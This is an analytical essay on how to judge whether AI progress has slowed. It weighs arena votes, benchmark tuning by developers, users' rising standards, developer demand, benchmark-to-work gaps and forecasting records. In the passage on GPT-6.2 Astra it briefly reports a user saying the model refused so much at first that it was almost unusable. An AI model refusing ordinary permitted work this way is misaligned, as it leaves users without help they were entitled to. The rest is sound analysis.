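Voters reward presentation as well as substance. Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blames voters who prefer long, confident and heavily formatted answers to correct ones. The 52% is a rough indication at best, because Surge has a commercial interest in casting doubt on free public votes and its reviewers could also be wrong.

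A rival ranking, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, suggests how much the way an answer is presented affects users' votes. In a version that includes models up to December 2025, the chat version of GPT-5 ranks 8th, while GPT-5 with medium reasoning ranks 24th, next to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The chat version of GPT-5.2 shares first place, and GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning ranks 11th. Reasoning drove much of the progress on benchmarks in 2025 but apparently did little to win these votes, so an analyst who relied on them would have missed much of that progress.

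Developers can also tune a model to win votes. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick reached second place on Arena in April 2025, surprising users who didn't find it that good. Meta had entered a special version "optimized for conversationality". The public version now ranks 260th, behind the original GPT-4o, which is almost a year older.

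Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena in one month before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, the group entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

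Arena replied, correctly, that this gap was within the margin of error. It also criticized the group's simulation of the gain from private testing. The paper reports that gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this choice determined the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive.

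A quick calculation supports Arena's position on luck. When models are evenly matched, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Among 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the highest rating is on average 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

But real versions differ. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, picking the best of 27 would gain about 42 points, and about 38 of those would remain however many new votes were collected. Arena thinks this is how a benchmark should find the best model. Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply didn't address cherry-picking, which gives companies a reason to game the ranking. His objection is stronger, because the lasting 38 points measure success at winning votes, and Maverick showed that this can be very different from usefulness.

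Private testing distorts the trend in ratings only if the practice changes. If every company always tests 20 versions, all ratings are too high by a similar amount and the slope is unaffected. If private testing spreads, progress looks faster than it is, and if the site restricts it, the next year's models may seem to stall.

### Users' standards rise

People often complain that an AI model has got worse. Sometimes the company did change it, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, show that complaints can grow even when a model stays the same. They analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

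Their reasoning starts from a simple account of a vote. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_a and q_b, and has a threshold r for an acceptable answer. The vote is "both are bad" when the better of the two falls short:

max(q_a, q_b) < r

If this vote becomes more common while the models don't change, either the site has changed or users have raised their standards, begun to notice more flaws, or asked harder questions.

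For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People had become harder to satisfy but still agreed about which model was better, since the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

Chen and colleagues found the same rise among returning voters, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. However, the study identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. The rise remained after they controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, but those controls are imperfect because the data contain only labels such as "complexity", not the prompts themselves. Harder questions may therefore explain part of the rise, though probably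 not all of it.

Across the whole site, an average model from August 2024 would have won about 78% of votes against an average model from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6% over those 15 months, so a satisfaction survey would have found no progress.

A real slowdown in AI progress might not make users less satisfied. If people judge a model against others they have tried, as Chen and colleagues think, their standards should rise more slowly when progress slows, so their satisfaction could stay level at almost any pace of progress.

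### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, often because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Altman said that the router, the system that picks a model for each question, had failed for part of launch day and made GPT-5 seem much dumber. Some subscribers were also angry about usage limits, which OpenAI then raised.

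Blind voters liked GPT-4o too, so nostalgia wasn't the only reason for the protest. In Arena's November 2026 ranking, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o is 101st, ahead of GPT-5 with high reasoning at 113th and the chat version of GPT-5 at 126th. The original GPT-4o from May 2024 is 236th, so OpenAI had made the model far more appealing without changing its name.

None of this conflicts with GPT-5's lead of about 21 ECI points over the original GPT-4o. GPT-5 was much better at difficult problems, but many people preferred GPT-4o for conversation. The backlash was therefore almost no evidence that progress had slowed, although it was good evidence that users had lost something they valued.

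Several kinds of change can produce the same complaint, and each needs a different check.

| What changed | What users notice | How to separate it from a loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Colder, shorter or less flattering answers | Have experts check whether the answers are correct, without rating their tone |
| Routing | Good and bad answers to similar questions | Send the questions directly to each model |
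| Usage limits | A weaker model takes over, or work stops | Repeat the task without a limit |
| Safety rules | More refusals | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Users' standards | Old strengths no longer impress | Ask the same people to judge a frozen model again |

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the people who complain

GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case because some of the complaints were about ability. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found it extremely intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and judged most of the feedback to be negative. Every, a company with about 30 staff that reviews new models on its own work, reported that nobody who tried Astra there switched back to it. Its reviewers thought the model wrote worse than before and stopped too early when building complete programs.

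People with very hard problems were much happier. One user finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Opus 5.5, and another praised proofs that Opus 5.5 couldn't produce. Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, up from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI still had to make its models nicer to work with.

Understanding an instruction and finishing a job are abilities, so complaints about them are more than matters of taste. Users may notice that a model lacks these abilities before benchmark scores reveal it. If Every's experience is typical, GPT-6.2 got better at hard, well-defined problems and worse at some everyday work.

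But reactions were inconsistent. In Mowshowitz's weekly roundup, the journalist Kelsey Piper called Astra the runaway winner at writing, the skill that had declined in Every's view. One user said that the model refused so much at first that it was almost unusable, then became good after an update. Another thought it was the smartest model he had used, but kept Opus 5.5 for routine coding because Astra used up his $20 plan too quickly.

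The people who post reactions also aren't a random sample. Suppose a new model is better for 30% of a million users, worse for 10% and no different for the rest. If 2% of the unhappy users post about it and 0.1% of the happy ones do, there will be 2,000 complaints and 300 compliments. About 87% of the posts will be negative, although three times as many people gained as lost. Professional reviewers like Every avoid this problem, but their work may not resemble other users' work.

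### Why developers buy less of the best

In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that the strongest models had become less appealing to developers. Developers spend their own money and can often switch models by changing a line of code, so their choices deserve more weight than social media posts. But demand for the best model can fall without any slowdown, for at least three reasons.

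Most people would accept a slightly lower-rated model for a small fraction of the price. According to Arena, a typical text task cost $0.46 with Fable 5.1 at its highest setting and $0.01 with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. MiMo's rating was 46 points below that of the top-rated model, so it would win about 43% of votes against that model.

Cheaper models can also become good enough. Suppose that a solved task is worth $5 to a developer, and that the best model costs $0.45 more per task than a cheap one:

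| | Best model solves | Cheap model solves | Extra value of the best model | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 85% | 60% | $1.25 | Best model |
| This year | 95% | 90% | $0.25 | Cheap model |

Both models improved, and the better one eliminated two thirds of its failures, but the developer stopped buying it. Something similar is happening within single companies. According to OpenAI, its Sol model scores within half a point of Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying buyers really want a good price per task. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a Meta model that costs $0.10 per million input tokens and does repetitive work while a bigger model plans.

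Rationing is the third reason. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's $200 monthly plan includes Opus 5.5 usage worth $11,726 at the prices developers pay, but $2,460 worth of Fable 5.2. Fable also costs twice as much per token, so a subscriber gets about 9.5 times as many tokens by choosing Opus. Many will choose Opus even if they think Fable is better.

A slowdown at the frontier would also narrow the gap between the best models and the cheap ones, and the same developers would leave. Their leaving therefore doesn't show whether frontier progress slowed or cheaper models caught up.

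### Usage and revenue

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. These figures measure actual use rather than stated opinions, but large customers often buy directly from the companies that make the models and so don't appear in them. Counting tokens can also exaggerate a shift toward cheap models.

Suppose a firm uses 100 million Fable 5.2 tokens a month, then adds 400 million tokens of routine work on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable's share of the firm's tokens falls from 100% to 20%, even though the firm uses it as much as before. At the November prices, with three input tokens for every output token, the firm pays about $1,600 for Fable and $105 for DeepSeek, so Fable still accounts for 94% of the spending.

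Total revenue, by contrast, can hide a slowdown in model improvement. If a company's users grow by 60% and each one uses 50% more tokens, revenue rises by 68% even after a 30% price cut, because 1.6 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.68. That growth could all come from people discovering what last year's model could already do. If the price cut were 60%, the same growth in use would leave revenue down 4%. When chips are scarce, revenue may also depend on how many customers a company can serve.

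Usage can jump when a model becomes just reliable enough for a new purpose. Mowshowitz reports that shopping by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base, as the agents became useful to ordinary consumers. But even a large improvement could leave usage unchanged if it didn't make the model reliable enough for any new purpose.

### User data that would be diagnostic

A blind test on a fixed set of tasks would avoid most of these problems. The organizers would collect tasks that users found difficult, keep them secret, and give several generations of models the same tools and budget. The people who supplied the tasks would judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and specialists would check separately whether the results were correct.

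If one generation beats its predecessor by 100 points and the next by only 50, such a test would need only about 400 tasks per comparison to detect the difference at two standard errors, as long as the votes are independent. The organizers would also have to include the same frozen models in every round to correct for voters' rising standards. This correction can work. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes on a frozen model's pairs fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

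User behavior could supplement votes. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents partly by whether people download the files they produce, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals are harder to influence with a pleasant tone than votes are. But Arena has already changed how it calculates two of the scores, so a trend is only meaningful if it recalculates the old results with the new method. Productivity studies are needed to show whether the files save people time.

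Companies could learn the most from experiments with their own customers. They could give randomly chosen subscribers equal quotas of the old and new models at the same price, then record which one each person uses for difficult work. If the preference for the new model weakened over several generations while blind tests still showed gains in ability as large as before, users would be getting less value from each advance. If the preference and the gains both shrank, progress on the work these people do would probably have slowed.

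## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Gains on tests carry over only partly to real work. The tasks that agents at OpenAI and Google complete reliably are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest, and programmers who write far more code with AI release only somewhat more software.

The gap between tests and real work is evidence about the pace of progress only if it is changing. If the tasks AI can handle at work are always a thirtieth as long as the benchmarks imply, both lengths double in the same amount of time, and the benchmarks give the right pace. If that fraction keeps shrinking, useful progress is slower than the benchmarks suggest.

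### Why scores can run ahead of usefulness

Benchmark designers need self-contained tasks that a program can grade, and most jobs contain few of those. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people. Goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterward about how well the work went.

When METR introduced the time horizon, it acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several of the differences METR named: a program could score every task, no task involved other agents, and few required the model to use a limited resource sparingly. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

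That result shows a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is widening. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that success rose at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. However, the newest models in the study date from early 2025, before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, or tuning models to the tests themselves, could widen the gap between test scores and performance in real work. According to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which relays a Bloomberg report, some Google employees doubted that Gemini 4 Argon was as good in practice as its leading scores implied. They complained that its programming was uneven, especially on websites and apps. This is only weak evidence of a gap, since other employees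 thought that Google had caught up with its rivals.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Even a perfect model may not speed up a whole job very much. If AI makes a share f of the work go s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI triples the speed of half of it. That half now takes 1 hour 40 minutes and the other half still takes five hours, so the whole job goes 1.5 times as fast.

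| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job if that share goes 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 2.7 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Along the top row, a huge improvement in the model makes the whole job only slightly faster. But better models also take on new kinds of work, which raises the share of the job they speed up. If that share rises from 50% to 80% while the speedup on it rises from 3x to 10x, the speedup for the whole job rises from 1.5x to 3.6x. Usefulness can therefore lag for a while because of bottlenecks and then catch up quickly.

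OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort as automation advances. In the ten-hour example, the part AI can't help with grows from half to three quarters of the working time.

OpenAI's later figures are consistent with a bottleneck. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the work agents did each day per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points that Epoch AI estimates for the whole frontier. This doesn't rule out a recent speed-up, because Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026)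 dates the elevenfold rise from May, and research takes months to reach a finished model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, similarly finds that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end.

### Naam's comparison

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), makes the most detailed case that benchmarks mislead. He compares the tasks that AI completes inside two companies with the tasks that benchmark trends say it should complete, both at 80% success:

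| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Task length in internal use | about 9 minutes | about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment |
| How many times longer the benchmark-based estimate is | 41 | 33 |
| Benchmark-based estimate that this implies | about 6 hours | about 9 hours |

He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. He also finds that the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast published in 2025, overestimated task lengths more than a hundredfold compared with the internal data, though this is an error in the forecast rather than in the tests.

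Naam's internal figures come from the companies' own publications. For its September post, OpenAI sorted researchers' requests by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judged which ones had succeeded from January to July. Google published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period, so it can't show a trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from November, extends the company's series:

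| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers allow a rough check on Naam's 16 minutes. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and success falls with length along the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses, the October figures put 50% success at 2.2 hours and 80% success at about 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because Naam adjusted his figure and this calculation extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. But the calculation shows that OpenAI's published data imply a figure of this order.

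### Is the comparison like for like?

The internal and benchmark figures differ in several ways besides how realistic the tasks are, and some of these differences are large enough to explain much of the gap.

Familiarity with the code is probably the largest factor. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know their code well, a task that METR would count as five hours might count as half an hour at OpenAI. In that extreme case, the apparent gaps of 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google would correspond to real gaps of about 3 and 4 times.

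Requests that no model could have fulfilled also shorten the 80% horizon a great deal. Suppose that 15% of requests fail because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest. On a curve as flat as the one fitted to October, tasks with 94% success are only an eighth as long as tasks with 80% success. The same 15% would shorten the 50% horizon by only about 40%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. Still, a small error in the assumed share of impossible requests would change the factor of 33 considerably.

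The benchmark figure is also an estimate. Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The frontier's ECI is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which alone changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Direct measurement isn't much more precise at this level. Lee notes that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Other differences could make the true gap larger. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear, and if many of those were failures, its success rates are too high. Researchers can also keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, whereas METR's models work alone. The November report describes its successes as autonomous, so the results of the two OpenAI reports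 shouldn't be combined into one series.

Some gap almost certainly remains after all these corrections. But the factors of 33 and 41 reflect both the difference between tests and work and differences in how people measured each.

### METR's messier tasks

METR has been trying to close this gap through benchmarks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The report evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and its title summarizes its position. It deals with the same problem as Naam's essay but isn't a reply to it, since the two appeared at about the same time.

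According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

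These results confirm that a model can be good at coding without having good judgment. They can't yet show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding ability, because a model could get much better at designing evaluations before it produced a useful one.

OpenAI's figures show that the unevenness isn't only a matter of judgment. Its agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 72% of technical questions, but on only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests to write code for running them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, success rates were 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on research infrastructure. The agents did worse on programming than on communication, although programs are usually easier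 to check than messages. This may just be because the programming requests were longer.

### What happens when people use AI at work

Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether AI saves time, but the best-known one is now out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed afterward that AI had made them about 20% faster.

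METR began a follow-up study in August 2025. Programmers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. But many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true benefit was larger. A trial becomes harder to run as the tool becomes more useful, because people refuse to be in the group without it.

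Later studies measured output instead of time. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, was 2.09 times the baseline. This is a large increase in activity, but a pull request may be a major feature or a corrected typo, and somebody usually has to review it.

Much of a gain in activity can be lost before it reaches output. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

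The bottleneck formula can reproduce these numbers. If coding goes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases rise by 30% when coding makes up about 36% of the work behind each one. That share is believable, given the time that planning, review and testing take. The match doesn't prove that the formula explains the numbers, because 180% is the upper end of the range and some of the extra code may have been worthless. The lack of extra downloads doesn't necessarily mean that AI failed, since users want only so much new software, however quickly programmers can make it.

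The heaviest users of agents at OpenAI value them highly. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A separate survey asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. These choices were hypothetical, and employees of an AI company are not typical users, but the answers suggest that recent gains extend beyond tests.

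### Is the gap widening?

A constant gap would only delay useful progress. At one doubling every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 20 months. Naam likewise notes that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His argument that there is a real problem therefore depends on the gap growing.

The answer from OpenAI's figures for March and October depends on the success rate. The table applies the curve from the rough check to both months and compares the result with a benchmark horizon that doubles every four months, or grows 3.4-fold in seven.

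| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth | Change in the gap to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.6 times | narrows by 7% |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | widens 1.3 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | widens 2.6 times |

For tasks that agents complete about half the time or less, progress inside OpenAI was nearly as fast as on the benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, it was much slower, which agrees with Naam. But the 80% figures, in the bottom row, are sensitive to small changes in the data. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 12% or 14% instead of 13%, the March figure at 80% would be 17 or 9 minutes, respectively.

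The requests probably changed as well. OpenAI warns that researchers may have altered the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved, and the effect could be large. If half of the requests are for monitoring and half are for code that runs models, the success rates above average 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of requests, the average rises to 63% with no change in the model. Researchers could also have started making harder and vaguer requests once agents became worth trying on them. That would hold down success on short tasks and make the gap at 80% seem to widen.

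Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and asking an agent and checking its work takes ten minutes. With 23% success, delegating saves 31 minutes on average. With 46% it saves 73 minutes, so the benefit more than doubled between March and October even though the agent still fails more often than not. If asking and checking take an hour and a half, delegating at 46% loses seven minutes on average, so the same improvement in the model doesn't yet save any time. Slow growth at 80% matters most for work where errors do serious damage or are hard to spot.

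There is good evidence of a large gap between test results and real work, but only weak evidence that it is widening. The only monthly data come from one company, cover less than a year, and show clear widening only at high reliability. The studies of developers' output show a gap between activity and finished products but don't follow it over time. Even a widening gap would mean only that useful progress is slower than the benchmarks suggest. Showing that useful progress has slowed would require comparing it with earlier progress, and at OpenAI success on long tasks at least doubled between March and October.

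## How should conflicting signs be weighed together?

To combine conflicting signs, ask how much more probable each one would be if progress had slowed than if it had not. This number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | slowdown) / P(observation | no slowdown)

A ratio of 1 means that the observation carries no information, however dramatic it looks. If p is the probability of a slowdown, the odds are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the starting odds by each ratio gives the updated odds, which can then be converted back into a probability.

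### A worked update

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that the pace of progress has halved, which is odds of 1 to 3. Four observations then arrive. All the chances in this table are assumptions that illustrate the method:

| Observation | Chance in a slowdown | Chance without one | Ratio | Probability of a slowdown afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A release disappoints people | 60% | 30% | 2 | 40% |
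| A saturated benchmark stays flat | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 42% |
| Users are unimpressed | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 49% |
| Scores rise steadily on new, hard tests | 15% | 75% | 0.2 | 16% |

The probability of a slowdown falls, even though three of the four signs point to one. Scores on a saturated benchmark would almost certainly stay flat whether or not the pace had halved, so their flatness changes the estimate by only two points. Scores on tests with headroom would seldom keep rising steadily if the pace had halved, so their steady rise outweighs the other three signs together.

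The ratio of 2 for a disappointing release is probably too high, because GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and GPT-5 all disappointed people within a six-month period in 2025 while the record ECI score stayed on trend.

The last ratio matters most. If contamination could easily produce a steady rise on the hard tests, the ratio might be 0.5, and the final probability would be 32%. Someone who starts at 50% instead of 25% and accepts all four ratios in the table ends at 36%. Two careful people can therefore disagree after seeing the same evidence, but they can find out where they disagree if they write down their ratios.

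Each likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim. Rising scores on hard tests are strong evidence against a slower pace of progress but weak evidence about returns to compute. If the ratio for falling returns is 0.8, a 25% estimate that returns are falling drops only to 21%.

### Counting one event several times

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each observation adds something that the earlier ones didn't imply. Suppose three newspapers write about the same disappointing release. A reader who counts the articles as three signs multiplies the odds by 8 instead of 2, which raises the probability from 25% to 73% instead of 40%. After including the other observations in the table, that reader ends at 43% instead of 16%.

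The reports of November 2024 are a real but less clear-cut case. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, written about a month later, describes how three back-to-back articles from The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg changed the industry's prevailing view. The articles covered troubles at three developers, so together they contained more information than any one alone. But they may not have been independent evidence, because journalists follow up one another's scoops and a shortage of fresh text could have affected all three developers at once.

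The ratio for the second article should be calculated assuming the first has already appeared. If a second article would follow the first 90% of the time in a slowdown and 85% of the time without one, its ratio is 1.06. If the third has the same ratio, all three articles together raise the probability of a slowdown from 25% to about 43%, barely more than the first article alone would.

The worked update may contain a milder version of the same mistake. If users are unimpressed mainly because they read bad reviews of the disappointing release, their reaction adds no new evidence, and the final probability is 13%. Signs of fast progress can overlap too. Five coding benchmarks that all rise after one company's new round of reinforcement learning are closer to one sign than to five.

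### The record of slowdown claims

A forecaster's record helps set the likelihood ratio for their next forecast. If someone would announce a slowdown 90% of the time when one is happening and 80% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is only about 1.1. But people often remember these forecasts as simply right or wrong, when most had several parts.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of scaling, argued that scaling laws describe how well models predict words, not how well they understand them. He thought scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns, because larger models were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

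Marcus's claim was wrong as a forecast of the pace of progress. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much better at reasoning, and the ECI record has risen faster since 2024 than before. But he was right that models would keep failing at tasks people find easy. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the top model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) was correct 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

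The evidence on Marcus's remedy is mixed. Google DeepMind's silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad came from systems that wrote proofs in a formal language, which a program could check step by step. That was close to what he had recommended. A year later, Stanford HAI reports, Gemini Deep Think raised the score from 28 points to 35, enough for gold, while working entirely in natural language and within the contest's time limit. But today's coding agents depend heavily on running programs and checking the output, which fits his advice.

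His later predictions were narrower and more accurate. In December 2022, he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would impress people but still invent facts and reason unreliably. Early in 2024, he predicted that the year would bring several models of about GPT-4's level, a price war, and no massive advance. The first two came true. The third was right about larger pretraining runs, as OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but wrong about the best available model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 finished the year 14 ECI points above GPT-4o, which is about a year's progress at the new, faster trend.

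The consensus of late 2024 also combined two claims, that larger pretraining runs would no longer achieve much and that longer reasoning would drive the next advances. The claim about reasoning was right about 2025. The claim about pretraining fits OpenAI's base models up to the end of 2025 but not those of 2026. Neither claim implied that AI as a whole was improving more slowly, although many people took the consensus that way.

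Narayanan and colleagues resisted that conclusion and made four points, which have held up unevenly:

- They called it premature to declare model scaling dead. The loss figures of 2026 proved them right.
- They thought industry leaders were hardly better informed than anyone else, and that commercial interests shaped what they said. The second half is fair, but the first half goes too far. OpenAI knew its base models' losses at the time, and outsiders didn't.
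- They expected longer reasoning to bring rapid gains in the short term, unpredictably and unevenly across fields. This was their best forecast. The gains were largest in math and programming.
- They described the link between capability and economic impact as extremely weak, with product development and adoption as the bottlenecks. AI has indeed increased programmers' activity far more than their releases. But a 30% increase in releases is a substantial effect, so "extremely weak" now seems too strong.

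Unlike the AI companies, expert panels have mostly erred by expecting too little progress. In 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks for mid-2022. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13%, but it was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, but it was about 67%. They were too optimistic about one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

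The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the math olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. We can use likelihood ratios to compare forecasters as well as hypotheses. AI did win gold, and the experts had given that outcome 3.7 times the probability the superforecasters had. This should shift trust toward the experts, though one event can't shift it very far.

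These panels' forecasts of test scores were too low, but none of the panels claimed that progress would slow down. Their error is a good reason to raise similar forecasts for tests, but not forecasts for real work, where the AI 2027 scenario's predictions were far too high.

### Claims that remain open

Three current predictions disagree about what happens next, and they are partly about different things.

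Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 on, which fits his argument that the cheap scaling of reinforcement learning is ending. Testing this forecast requires a numerical definition of "appreciable", such as a drop from 15 to 10 ECI points a year.

Even then, the forecast could come true for reasons other than Ord's. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals to slow frontier development for safety. If Anthropic's six-week delay held back the frontier for all six weeks, it would explain 1.7 of the 5 missing points. The article also gives a commercial motive, which is that slower development could make Anthropic more profitable, because only 27% of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went toward serving paid use.

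Borrowing is also becoming more expensive for some of the companies building data centers. According to Világgazdaság, the extra interest that lenders demand to cover the risk of default rose over three months by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.78 for Oracle. Expensive credit could therefore slow the growth of compute, and so slow AI progress, even if returns to scaling have not fallen.

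The second prediction comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes an expert panel's report every five years. Smith (2026) lists the 12 takeaways of the November 2026 edition in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years but is running into constraints on data and compute, which shifts the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. The last is that the pace of development has been unprecedented and, if it continues, the next five years should be just as surprising.

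These two takeaways are compatible because the first is about what developers can add and the second about how fast AI has improved. But they have produced opposite headlines. The headline on Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, was that scaling "is running out of road", while a summary on Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance". Someone who reads only headlines could count the same report as evidence for both sides.

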